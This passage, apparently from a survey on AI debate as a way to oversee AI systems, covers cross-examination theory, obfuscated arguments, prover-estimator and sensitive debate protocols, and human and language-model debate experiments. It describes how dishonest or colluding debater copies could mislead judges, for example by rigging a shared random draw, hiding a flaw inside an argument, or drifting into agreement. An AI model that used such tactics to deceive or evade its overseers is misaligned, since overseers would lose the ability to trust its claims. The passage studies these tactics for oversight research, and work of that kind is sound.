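Now suppose the copies can pass messages during questioning. When the first copy answers "red", the second learns this and answers "blue". They can do this for every border Bob tries, even though no valid colouring exists. If they can only agree on a colouring in advance, it will give the same colour to at least two neighbouring regions, and Bob can catch them by asking about that border. The judge can therefore still catch a false claim when the debaters share a script, but messages sent during questioning can prevent this.

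Questions like this one belong to NEXP, the class in which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Ordinary debate is limited to PSPACE because an algorithm can find the winner by searching the possible transcripts one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript. Most theorists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. If copies can share everything they hear, they act as a single debater and the judge is limited to PSPACE again.

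The extra power of cross-examination matters for claims about things too large to describe. The counting game worked because Alice could state each count in a few digits. Barnes and colleagues consider a very long computation whose memory would not fit in the transcript. Alice can describe the memory at the halfway point only loosely, so she can reinterpret her description after every challenge. Cross-examination prevents this by letting Bob ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step.

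Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved around 1990 that a judge who tosses coins can also settle every NEXP question by questioning two separated provers, with no critic. A judge who checked one border at random would almost certainly miss a single fault among 2⁶⁰ regions, so their proof uses algebra to spread the fault out, as the proof that IP = PSPACE does. In debate, Bob points to the fault, so debate still works when part of the checking depends on human judgement. But he has to find the bad border first, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to do so.

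### Checking one step of a long computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in their work on doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater does only slightly more work than the problem itself requires. In their protocol with cross-examination, Alice carries out a computation of *T* steps and writes down every step. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the version based on halving, the judge also has to read descriptions of the program's memory, so its work grows with the size of that memory. With cross-examination, the judge doesn't have to read these descriptions.

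Alice's message here is a script, but this costs the judge nothing, because Bob reads it before he speaks.

Separate copies have a different use when human judgements are noisy, meaning that people asked the same question sometimes disagree. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice has to estimate the probability that a person would say a study has a clear methodological flaw. If she gives 75%, the protocol draws a random number to decide whether the computation continues with "yes" or "no".

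Neither debater can be trusted to draw the random number alone, so both contribute to it. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, Bob gets one from a copy of Alice, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If either number is random, so is the result. But if the copies could communicate, a dishonest debater could see the other number before choosing its own, and so control the result. For example, if the honest side gives 0.62 and the dishonest side wants 0.10, the dishonest side can give 0.48, which makes the sum 1.10.

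If Bob thinks the 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people about that one study. Alice wins if their answers come close enough to 75%. The number of people needed stays constant however long the computation is, but it depends on how much small errors in the probabilities can change the final answer. Even in an easy case, where an error in the probabilities changes the final probability by no more than its own size, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements, which is too many to run in practice.

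Alice must also be able to write out the complete argument in terms people could judge. For a large software change, she would have to explain in advance how and why every part works. Irving and colleagues had hoped a debate could follow one path through an argument too large for anyone to write down.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Following one path works only if Bob knows which one to follow, and in an obfuscated argument he doesn't. The standard example uses a number *x* that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows *x* is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor *x*, and the widely used RSA encryption system is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently.

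If *x* has 2,048 binary digits, its smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so Bob would have to guess the correct half about a thousand times in a row.

Cross-examination doesn't help him, because Alice isn't changing her meaning and her copies all give the same answers. She has committed herself to a false claim but doesn't know which one it is either.

Barnes met a similar case in physics while playing both debaters on a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued for a difference using Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say where. Playing both sides made no difference, because she didn't know where the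 flaw was in either role.

Dishonest debaters can also spread an error across many parts of an argument. Suppose Alice and Bob can count primes exactly in short ranges but only estimate the number in long ones. Alice claims a total that is 1,000 too high and divides the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. Both counts look plausible, so Bob has to pick one at random to challenge, and the half he picks is only 500 too high. After ten halvings the excess is about one, and after a few more Alice is probably defending a correct count.

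If the judge rejected every argument that a critic called flawed without saying where, a dishonest critic could get a long, correct proof rejected. Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation emerged naturally in the OpenAI debates. Barnes was more cautious when she spoke to Filan. She said her team had constructed several obfuscated arguments and thought that debaters could get good at making them with practice, but had not robustly shown this by experiment.

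### Making the claimant find the error

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can consistently say that each step is 90% likely to be true and that the whole argument is certainly false, because he is sure that one step is wrong. Whichever step Alice picks, Bob's 90% is a reasonable estimate, so she gains very little. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level further down, Bob's error shrinks from one in ten to one in a hundred.

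An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could reject a good argument by casting a little doubt on each step. The protocol protects her only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. When all ten steps of an argument have to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk. If 66 of 99 research papers support a conclusion and a simple majority is enough, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

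Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels of subclaims:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, with not much more computing power than she has, who holds her average reward to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

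Lying therefore reduces her reward on average. The second guarantee holds even without stability, so an unstable argument can lead the judge to reject a true claim but gives a liar no advantage. Mathematical proofs are a difficult case because a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that did not support the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

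The guarantee against lying has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right result on any particular one. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this factor is already about a billion, and with 99 papers it is far too large to be practical. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so she must settle on hers before he chooses his. A fixed strategy isn't a script, since her messages can still depend on what Bob says. The proof shows that a winning strategy for Bob exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody could carry out the construction because it requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

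### Arguments that can survive a mistake

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, meaning that ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim by lottery and the debate continues on that. At the last level, a person checks the single remaining claim.

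Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported or wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, one bad paper would overturn the majority. Bob might then have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too fragile.

In general, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 per debate, so he needs about 190 debates for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Checking every subclaim at the bottom would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. The counting game fits the same formula. Both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2, and ten halvings give 1/2¹⁰, the same 1 in 1,024 chance that Bob had when he guessed at random.

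Bob has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which of her subclaims is false. As in the counting game, though, Alice must not learn his choices before she commits to her answers.

Li and colleagues prove that this works on every individual question, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Neither is true of prover-estimator debate, though an honest Alice never loses there if she can find a sufficiently stable argument and answer all its subclaims.

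That last guarantee assumes that the person at the end never makes a mistake. If this person erred 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Counting her losses would help only slightly, because a dishonest Alice might lose as few as 1.6% of her debates. The protocol would need a way to handle such mistakes before anyone could use it like this.

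Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. With ρ = 4 at every step and three levels, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgements, including those Bob predicts for himself. To do much better, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge, or find a way to use what Bob knows about the subclaims.

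If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a second debater, which would remove the risk of collusion between debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves the result of a computation that relies on human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. If an argument is fragile, so that one wrong step changes the answer, the judge still needs a rival debater who can find that step and is willing to point it out.

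## Human debaters: arguments written in advance and live exchange

In theory, a judge loses a great deal when debaters stop answering each other, but the evidence from people is harder to interpret. In 2022 and 2023, a group at New York University published three studies in which people argued about long stories. When the two sides wrote their arguments separately, the arguments did not help the judges. When the debaters argued live, judges did better than with a single expert. The live exchange may not explain the difference, because much else changed between the studies, and one of them included replies and still found no benefit.

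### Questions about a long story

All three studies took their questions from *QuALITY*, a reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most are science fiction stories. Writers read a whole text and then wrote multiple-choice questions about it.

Pang and colleagues tested which questions needed careful reading by giving five people 45 seconds for each one, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. A question counted as hard if most of these people got it wrong while people with unlimited time got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard. With unlimited time, the majority answer of three new readers was right on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

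The test suits debate because researchers can make one person an expert by letting them read the story and keep another a novice by withholding it or limiting their time with it. For the debates, they kept only two of the four answer options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

### Arguments written apart

In the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced freelance writers read each story and argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. The two arguments for a question were written independently, so neither responded to the other. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend. The writers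 were therefore scripted but opposed, as in double consultancy.

These judges could look at the story, unlike the judge in double consultancy. They were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story, the quotations and the arguments, and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. For comparison, workers also answered questions with the story alone, or with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

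In about half of the questions, the wrong option had misled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. Workers answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments added. On the other questions too, workers did best with the story and quotations but no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

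The time limit may be partly to blame. The typical worker took 54 seconds when given the quotations and 57 seconds when given the arguments as well. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take most people more than half a minute to read, so workers must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading. But workers who reported reading the arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who ignored them, and giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made little difference in pilot tests.

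Parrish and colleagues suggested another explanation, that debate may help only when each side points out flaws in the other's argument, which their writers had no chance to do.

### One reply to each argument

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. New writers saw both original arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one of them. The researchers told them to answer that argument rather than make a new case for the other side. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the replies defending correct answers and 85% of those defending wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument.

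One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. In reply, the honest debater pointed out that the story mentions no bounty hunters. The dishonest debater called the true argument "deceptive" and said the masters were probably bounty hunters, judging by the context. The debate ended with each side accusing the other of misreading the story. In a third round, the honest debater could have demanded a quotation that mentioned a bounty hunter.

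The judges also had better conditions than before. The researchers hired 32 people, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each verdict. Judges gave one verdict after the first arguments and another after the replies, and could abstain. On other questions, they saw the quotations from both rounds without the arguments. Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage unsure judges to abstain.

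| Reward for abstaining | What judges saw besides the story | Correct at first verdict | Correct at second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Quotations | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Weaker | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Stronger | Quotations | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Stronger | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

The replies changed the accuracy of the second verdict by less than one percentage point under either reward. With the weaker reward, accuracy fell by 0.6 points after judges read the replies and did not change when they saw only new quotations. With the stronger reward, it rose by 4.1 points with replies and by 3.4 points without them. Among verdicts where the judge chose an answer, neither the arguments nor the replies had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

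The judges still had room to improve. With the weaker reward, and excluding abstentions, their final verdicts were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, well below what careful readers achieve.

### Debating live

For the third study, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. This time the judge could not open the story at all. Each debate went as follows:

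1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and says how likely each answer is to be correct.
2. The two debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge can comment, ask questions and update the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters reply in turn. Each speech has at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software certifies as genuine.
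5. After each round, the judge either pays a small penalty to continue or ends the debate.

A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability *p* after continuing *t* times scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. This rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence. Each debater scored log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

These scores set the debaters against each other but were not exactly zero-sum. If the judge moves from 50% to 90% in favour of Alice, she gains 0.85 points and Bob loses 2.32. If two debaters meet many times and win equally often, each averages −1.74 points when every judge ends at 90% for one side, but −1 when every judge stays at 50%. Both could therefore gain by agreeing to leave judges unsure. Participants did not learn who their opponents were until after the debate, which would have made such an agreement hard to arrange. A training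 system that used this reward for two copies of one model would lack that protection.

In the consultancy sessions used for comparison, the expert had twice as much space per round as each debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were wrong or open to argument.

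The 10-point gap is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 21 points. One more correct verdict in a consultancy would have pushed the *p*-value above 0.05. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, *p* was 0.0487. The judges also had much more practice with debate, because debates began in February 2023 and the team only developed the consultancy format in June.

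Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than consultants did (5.8%). In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent could have supplied it. But that opponent might not have needed to hear the consultant first, since a scripted advocate for the other answer could have quoted the same passage.

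In six of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could reply, so the debate was in effect a double consultancy. This would be evidence that replies help only if judges who stopped that early were wrong more often than those who continued.

### The same format with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues also ran their protocol with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters, but kept human judges. The judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, which is no significant difference.

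GPT-4 could read everything its opponent wrote but made little use of it. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and human debaters 2.5. About 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which left an opponent less to expose. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, it misled judges in only 13% of sessions, compared with 40% for human consultants. The result therefore reflects the abilities of a 2023 model as much as it reflects debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports later experiments on a similar task, in which judges did better with AI debate than with consultancy.

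### What else changed

If we line up the three human studies, the amount of exchange is only one of many differences.

| | Separate arguments | One reply to each argument | Live debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text | Full text | Only what debaters quoted |
| Judge's time | 90 seconds | Five minutes per verdict | No limit, but a penalty for each extra round |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Allowed every round |
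| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 people chosen in a pilot | The 19 participants, with feedback and practice |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | One expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time |
| Effect of debate | No gain | No gain | 10 points higher |

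The comparison in the second-to-last row matters most, because the studies used different baselines. The 2022 studies compared debate with judges who could read the story and some well-chosen quotations. The 2023 study compared it with judges who depended on one expert and knew that the expert might be lying. Debate could easily improve on the 2023 baseline without improving on the 2022 one. The 2022 studies had no consultancy condition, and the 2023 study did not test judges who saw only the quotations. The results therefore do not contradict each other, and we cannot subtract one from another to find the value of live exchange.

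Hiding the story from judges could also have produced a benefit even if the replies did not help. Judges who have the full text can ignore both debaters and search for the answer, as some of the online workers did, while judges without it have to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues list this wider gap in knowledge as one explanation for why they found a benefit when the earlier studies did not, and they warn against comparing the raw accuracies.

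They also tried pilot debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. The debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and judges were left with basic misunderstandings. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. These are impressions from a pilot, without accuracy figures, but they suggest that some of the value came from the exchange between judge and debaters. Questions are not always necessary, though, since the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues improved after reading finished debates.

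The effect of practice is harder to assess. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, called the project "a pretty intensive multi-month effort" and said that accuracy reached about 84% in its later stages. He also described two partly overlapping safeguards: the opponent, and a judge who refuses to be confident without a fully satisfactory argument. A cautious judge can also protect against a lone consultant, so caution alone does not explain the gap between debate and consultancy. It could explain much of the difference between these judges and the hurried online workers of 2022.

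### What the replies in 2022 could not test

The two-turn study is the best evidence against attributing the 2023 result to replies alone. It had real replies, selected judges and enough time to read everything, but the replies made almost no difference. Anyone who attributes the result to live exchange therefore needs to identify what it includes that these replies lacked.

One plausible answer is that replies can help a judge both by exposing misleading claims and by deterring debaters from making them. The sequel reused arguments written for the first study, which had no rebuttals, so the replies could not deter anything. The people who wrote the replies also knew that nobody would answer them. In the live debates, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who invented a bounty hunter risked having to defend the claim.

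Michael and colleagues give this as one reason their debaters may have made more reliable arguments, but they did not test it. Debaters may also need several rounds to expose a false claim, or the 2022 judges may have had no use for replies because they could check the story themselves.

### An experiment that changes one thing

Researchers could isolate the effect of the exchange between debaters by varying only whether each debater can read the other's speeches. They would keep the hidden stories, participants, number of rounds and length limits the same, and assign questions to the two versions at random. In both versions, each debater would write three speeches and the judge would read all six. The version in which debaters can't read each other's speeches would be a form of double consultancy.

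The judge's questions would spoil this comparison, because a judge who asks Alice to explain a passage that Bob has quoted reveals part of his argument to her, even in the closed version. The simplest solution is to ban questions in both versions. Any reliable difference in accuracy would then come from the debaters' ability to read each other's arguments, including its effect on what they are willing to claim. If judges were equally accurate in both versions, and more accurate than with a single consultant who wrote as much as the two debaters together, the benefit would come from having an advocate for each answer.

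Researchers could test the other explanations separately by running the live format with and without the judge's questions, or by giving half of the judges five minutes with the story. If debate didn't help the judges who had access to the story, the 2023 result would depend on hiding the text from judges.

Researchers would need about 260 debates in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 84% versus 74%. If the exchange accounts for only half of that gap, they would need more than 900. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions across their four conditions, and took nearly a year from their first pilots to their final results. Language models can produce many more debates, and Arnesen and colleagues later used them to compare debate with double consultancy directly.

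## AI debates with hidden turns, finished transcripts and prescribed rhetoric

Language models can argue the same question many times under different rules, so researchers can limit the exchange slightly and measure how much worse the judge does. They have hidden each debater's current speech from the other, given the judge a finished transcript with no chance to ask questions, and prescribed how one side must argue. The debaters still defended opposite answers in all of these experiments.

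### Why debaters write at the same time

Speaking order can help either debater. In OpenAI's 2019 debates between people, dishonest debaters won by speaking first and framing the problem. Whoever speaks last can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate for three sequential rounds and Alice always goes first. She can reply to Bob's first two speeches, and he can reply to all three of hers. In three simultaneous rounds, neither can reply to the other's last speech, so each gets two replies. A debate with *n* sequential rounds has 2*n* − 1 replies, and one with *n* simultaneous rounds has 2*n* − 2. Hiding the current speech therefore removes one reply, however long the debate is. That is the only reply in a one-round debate and one of five in a three-round debate.

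Simultaneous rounds also delay replies. Bob answers Alice's first speech while she is writing her second, and by the time the judge reads his objection, she may have moved on to another argument. In theory, this lengthens the debate without making it less powerful. The counting game would still work with simultaneous rounds if Alice and Bob took turns staying silent, though it would need up to twice as many rounds.

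Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared the two formats on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models debated each other, with three speeches per side, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. In sequential debates the judge significantly favoured the second speaker.

The extra reply is one possible reason. Another is that the judge favors whatever it reads last. Model judges do have biases of this sort. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that swapping the positions of the two answers could reverse a model's verdict on the same arguments. With simultaneous rounds, researchers can correct for this by showing the judge both orders and averaging the results, because neither speech in a round refers to the other. They can't do this with a sequential debate, because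 Bob would then be answering a speech the judge hadn't yet read. The 2025 experiment therefore can't separate the value of an extra reply from a preference for the later speech. Its two formats also differed in how the debaters got their sides. In the sequential debates, one model chose which position to defend, while in the simultaneous debates every model argued both.

These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment measured who won and not whether the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues used questions with known answers and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two speaking orders. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a judge sides with the honest debater 75% of the time when order has no effect, and speaking second adds ten percentage points to either debater's chances. The honest debater then wins 85% of the time when speaking second and 65% when speaking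 first. If both orders are equally common, the judge still sides with the honest debater 75% of the time on average.

A large order bias can therefore leave average accuracy unchanged. The bias would still matter in training, because each debater's reward would depend partly on when it spoke.

### What the later rounds added

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions for each, and found that changing the number of turns had little effect on the results. This suggests that the debaters' replies to each other did not help these judges much, so the judges would probably lose little if the debaters wrote their turns simultaneously.

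In the other 2024 experiment, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 questions from the *QuALITY* reading test for up to six rounds, presenting their arguments simultaneously in each round. Model judges that could not see the stories gave verdicts after different numbers of rounds. The judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate.

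A one-round simultaneous debate is in effect double consultancy, and adding replies to it did not make these judges noticeably more accurate. The researchers suspected that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, partly because honest debaters chose poor quotations and often repeated old ones instead of finding new evidence. But GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness ratings of the dishonest side's draft speeches fell from round to round. Longer transcripts may instead have confused the weaker judges.

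The researchers kept three rounds for their main experiments because a debater needs the second round to criticise and the third to defend. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, nobody reported usually deciding after the first round, and seven said that more than three rounds would be useful. However, the researchers did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, so they could not measure whether extra rounds made the judges more accurate.

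### Reading a finished transcript

A judge who reads a finished transcript can't ask either debater to explain a confusing point. To find out what that costs, the researchers behind *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had people judge two versions of the same format:

- In *static* debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, and the judge then read the whole transcript.
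- In *interactive* debate, the judge could also write a comment or question after a round, which both debaters saw before writing their next speeches.

The debaters could read the story and quote from it. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. To make the debaters stronger, the researchers generated 16 drafts of every speech and had a model choose the most persuasive. They also ran static and interactive versions of consultancy. In the static one, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person then read the exchange. Across the four formats, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

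Human judges were about 88% accurate in both static and interactive debates, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (*p* = 0.001) and the interactive one (*p* = 0.048).

With about 240 verdicts per format, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from asking questions, but a large benefit is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between static and interactive debate is roughly six percentage points either way, and somewhat wider if we account for each judge having judged many debates.

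The result surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. It also differs from the New York University pilots, in which debates with a silent judge went badly. But honest debaters in those pilots could stop too soon, while the debates here always lasted three rounds. The pilots' poor results may therefore have come more from the stopping rule than from the judge's silence.

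Model judges didn't become more accurate either when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds, and their accuracy tended to fall. In static debates, without these questions, GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time, compared with 54% for consultancy and 48% with no help.

### Why people still chose wrong answers

The researchers read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong human verdict and noted what had contributed to the mistake. One mistake could have several causes.

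| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The honest debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer required a large inference from the story | 14% |
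| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |
| The honest debater did not address the judge's question | 5% |

The second row, which the researchers called "lack of clash", is the most direct evidence here about responsiveness. Although the debaters could read each other's earlier speeches, the honest one didn't make adequate use of them in about a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong.

The percentages are consistent with 57 wrong debate verdicts, 15 of which involved a lack of clash. Those 15 were about 3% of all the debates, so if better replies had corrected every one, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 91%. This doesn't measure the full value of replies, because the researchers did not examine how many correct verdicts depended on a good reply. Still, the debaters seem to have caused more wrong verdicts by overlooking evidence than by ignoring each other.

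Unanswered questions from the judge contributed to only about three wrong verdicts, which fits the finding that questions made no difference. In consultancy, by contrast, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, despite questioning throughout. Unlike an opponent who has read the story, a judge often doesn't know what to ask for.

Judges who read a finished transcript also can't question the debaters, and these accuracies don't measure the effect of losing that safeguard. If one author has written both sides of a debate in advance, a judge's unexpected question may reveal it, because the script contains no answer. An author who is still controlling both debaters could make up answers during the debate. Every transcript in this experiment came from two debaters told to beat each other, so the 88% accuracy doesn't measure how well people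 would judge a staged debate.

### When the judge cannot check the facts

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also used finished transcripts, with three rounds of simultaneous speeches of at most 100 words each. It covered little-known facts about science and technology instead of hidden stories. In one debate, the correct statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement was that the country had only paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

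Each participant chose a statement and reported a confidence level, read the debate, and then did both again. Measuring beliefs first made it possible to count changes of mind in each direction:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Correct after | 53 | 39 |
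| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

People who read a debate switched from a wrong answer to a right one far more often than the reverse. People who dealt with a single consultant changed their minds more often (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92 for debate), but about equally in both directions. They ended up more confident but no more accurate.

The gain from debate was statistically significant (*p* = .028), but final accuracy was modest. Of 92 final choices between two statements, 53 (57.6%) were correct, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 47% to 68%, so guessing could have produced this result. The groups were also too small to show that debate left people more accurate than consultancy did. The rough interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate.

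The gap between 58% here and 88% in the 2024 experiment probably has more to do with evidence than with the debate format. In the aircraft debate, the honest debater pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants were told not to look anything up, so they had to decide whom to believe. In the 2024 experiment, a debater could settle such a dispute with a verified quotation. The researchers there had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story.

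Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. These are the results for judges with no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
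| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models' training data probably included these facts, so the debates gave them little new information, while the three small models at the bottom of the table may have been unable to weigh the arguments. We can't tell whether the finished transcripts caused the declines, because the experiment had no version in which judges could question the debaters.

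### Debaters who drift into agreement

Carro and colleagues worried that their two debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, would drift towards the same position. The copy defending the false statement probably knew it was false, and could drift without admitting defeat. In the aircraft debate, for example, that copy could talk about government research spending and never deny that Concorde flew. The two debaters would then give the same history with different emphasis, and the judge would have no disagreement to decide.

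To prevent this, each debater had to argue from a broader claim that fitted its statement. The dishonest debater in the aircraft debate had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, even if this conflicted with its own knowledge. The instructions also banned conceding, and the ban was repeated before every speech.

Drift of this kind is a form of coordination that nobody plans. Each copy follows a habit that it acquired in training, and because both copies had the same training, their separate choices fit together as if they had followed a joint plan. Telling the debaters to win doesn't rule this out if the habit is stronger than the instruction. (These debaters had only instructions to win, and no training that rewarded them for it.)

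Drift alone isn't collusion, since it doesn't necessarily make the judge less accurate. If both copies are drawn towards the truth, the judge will hear the right answer. But researchers could then mistake a debater's concession for evidence that debate exposes lies, and would learn little about a model that was willing to keep lying. Drift is more dangerous when the two copies share a false belief, because both may end up defending it and neither will object.

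Other experiments show the worry is reasonable. In the 2024 work on persuasive debaters, models defending wrong answers often conceded. The researchers reduced these concessions by rewriting the instructions and using the most tempting wrong answer for each story, which was easier to defend.

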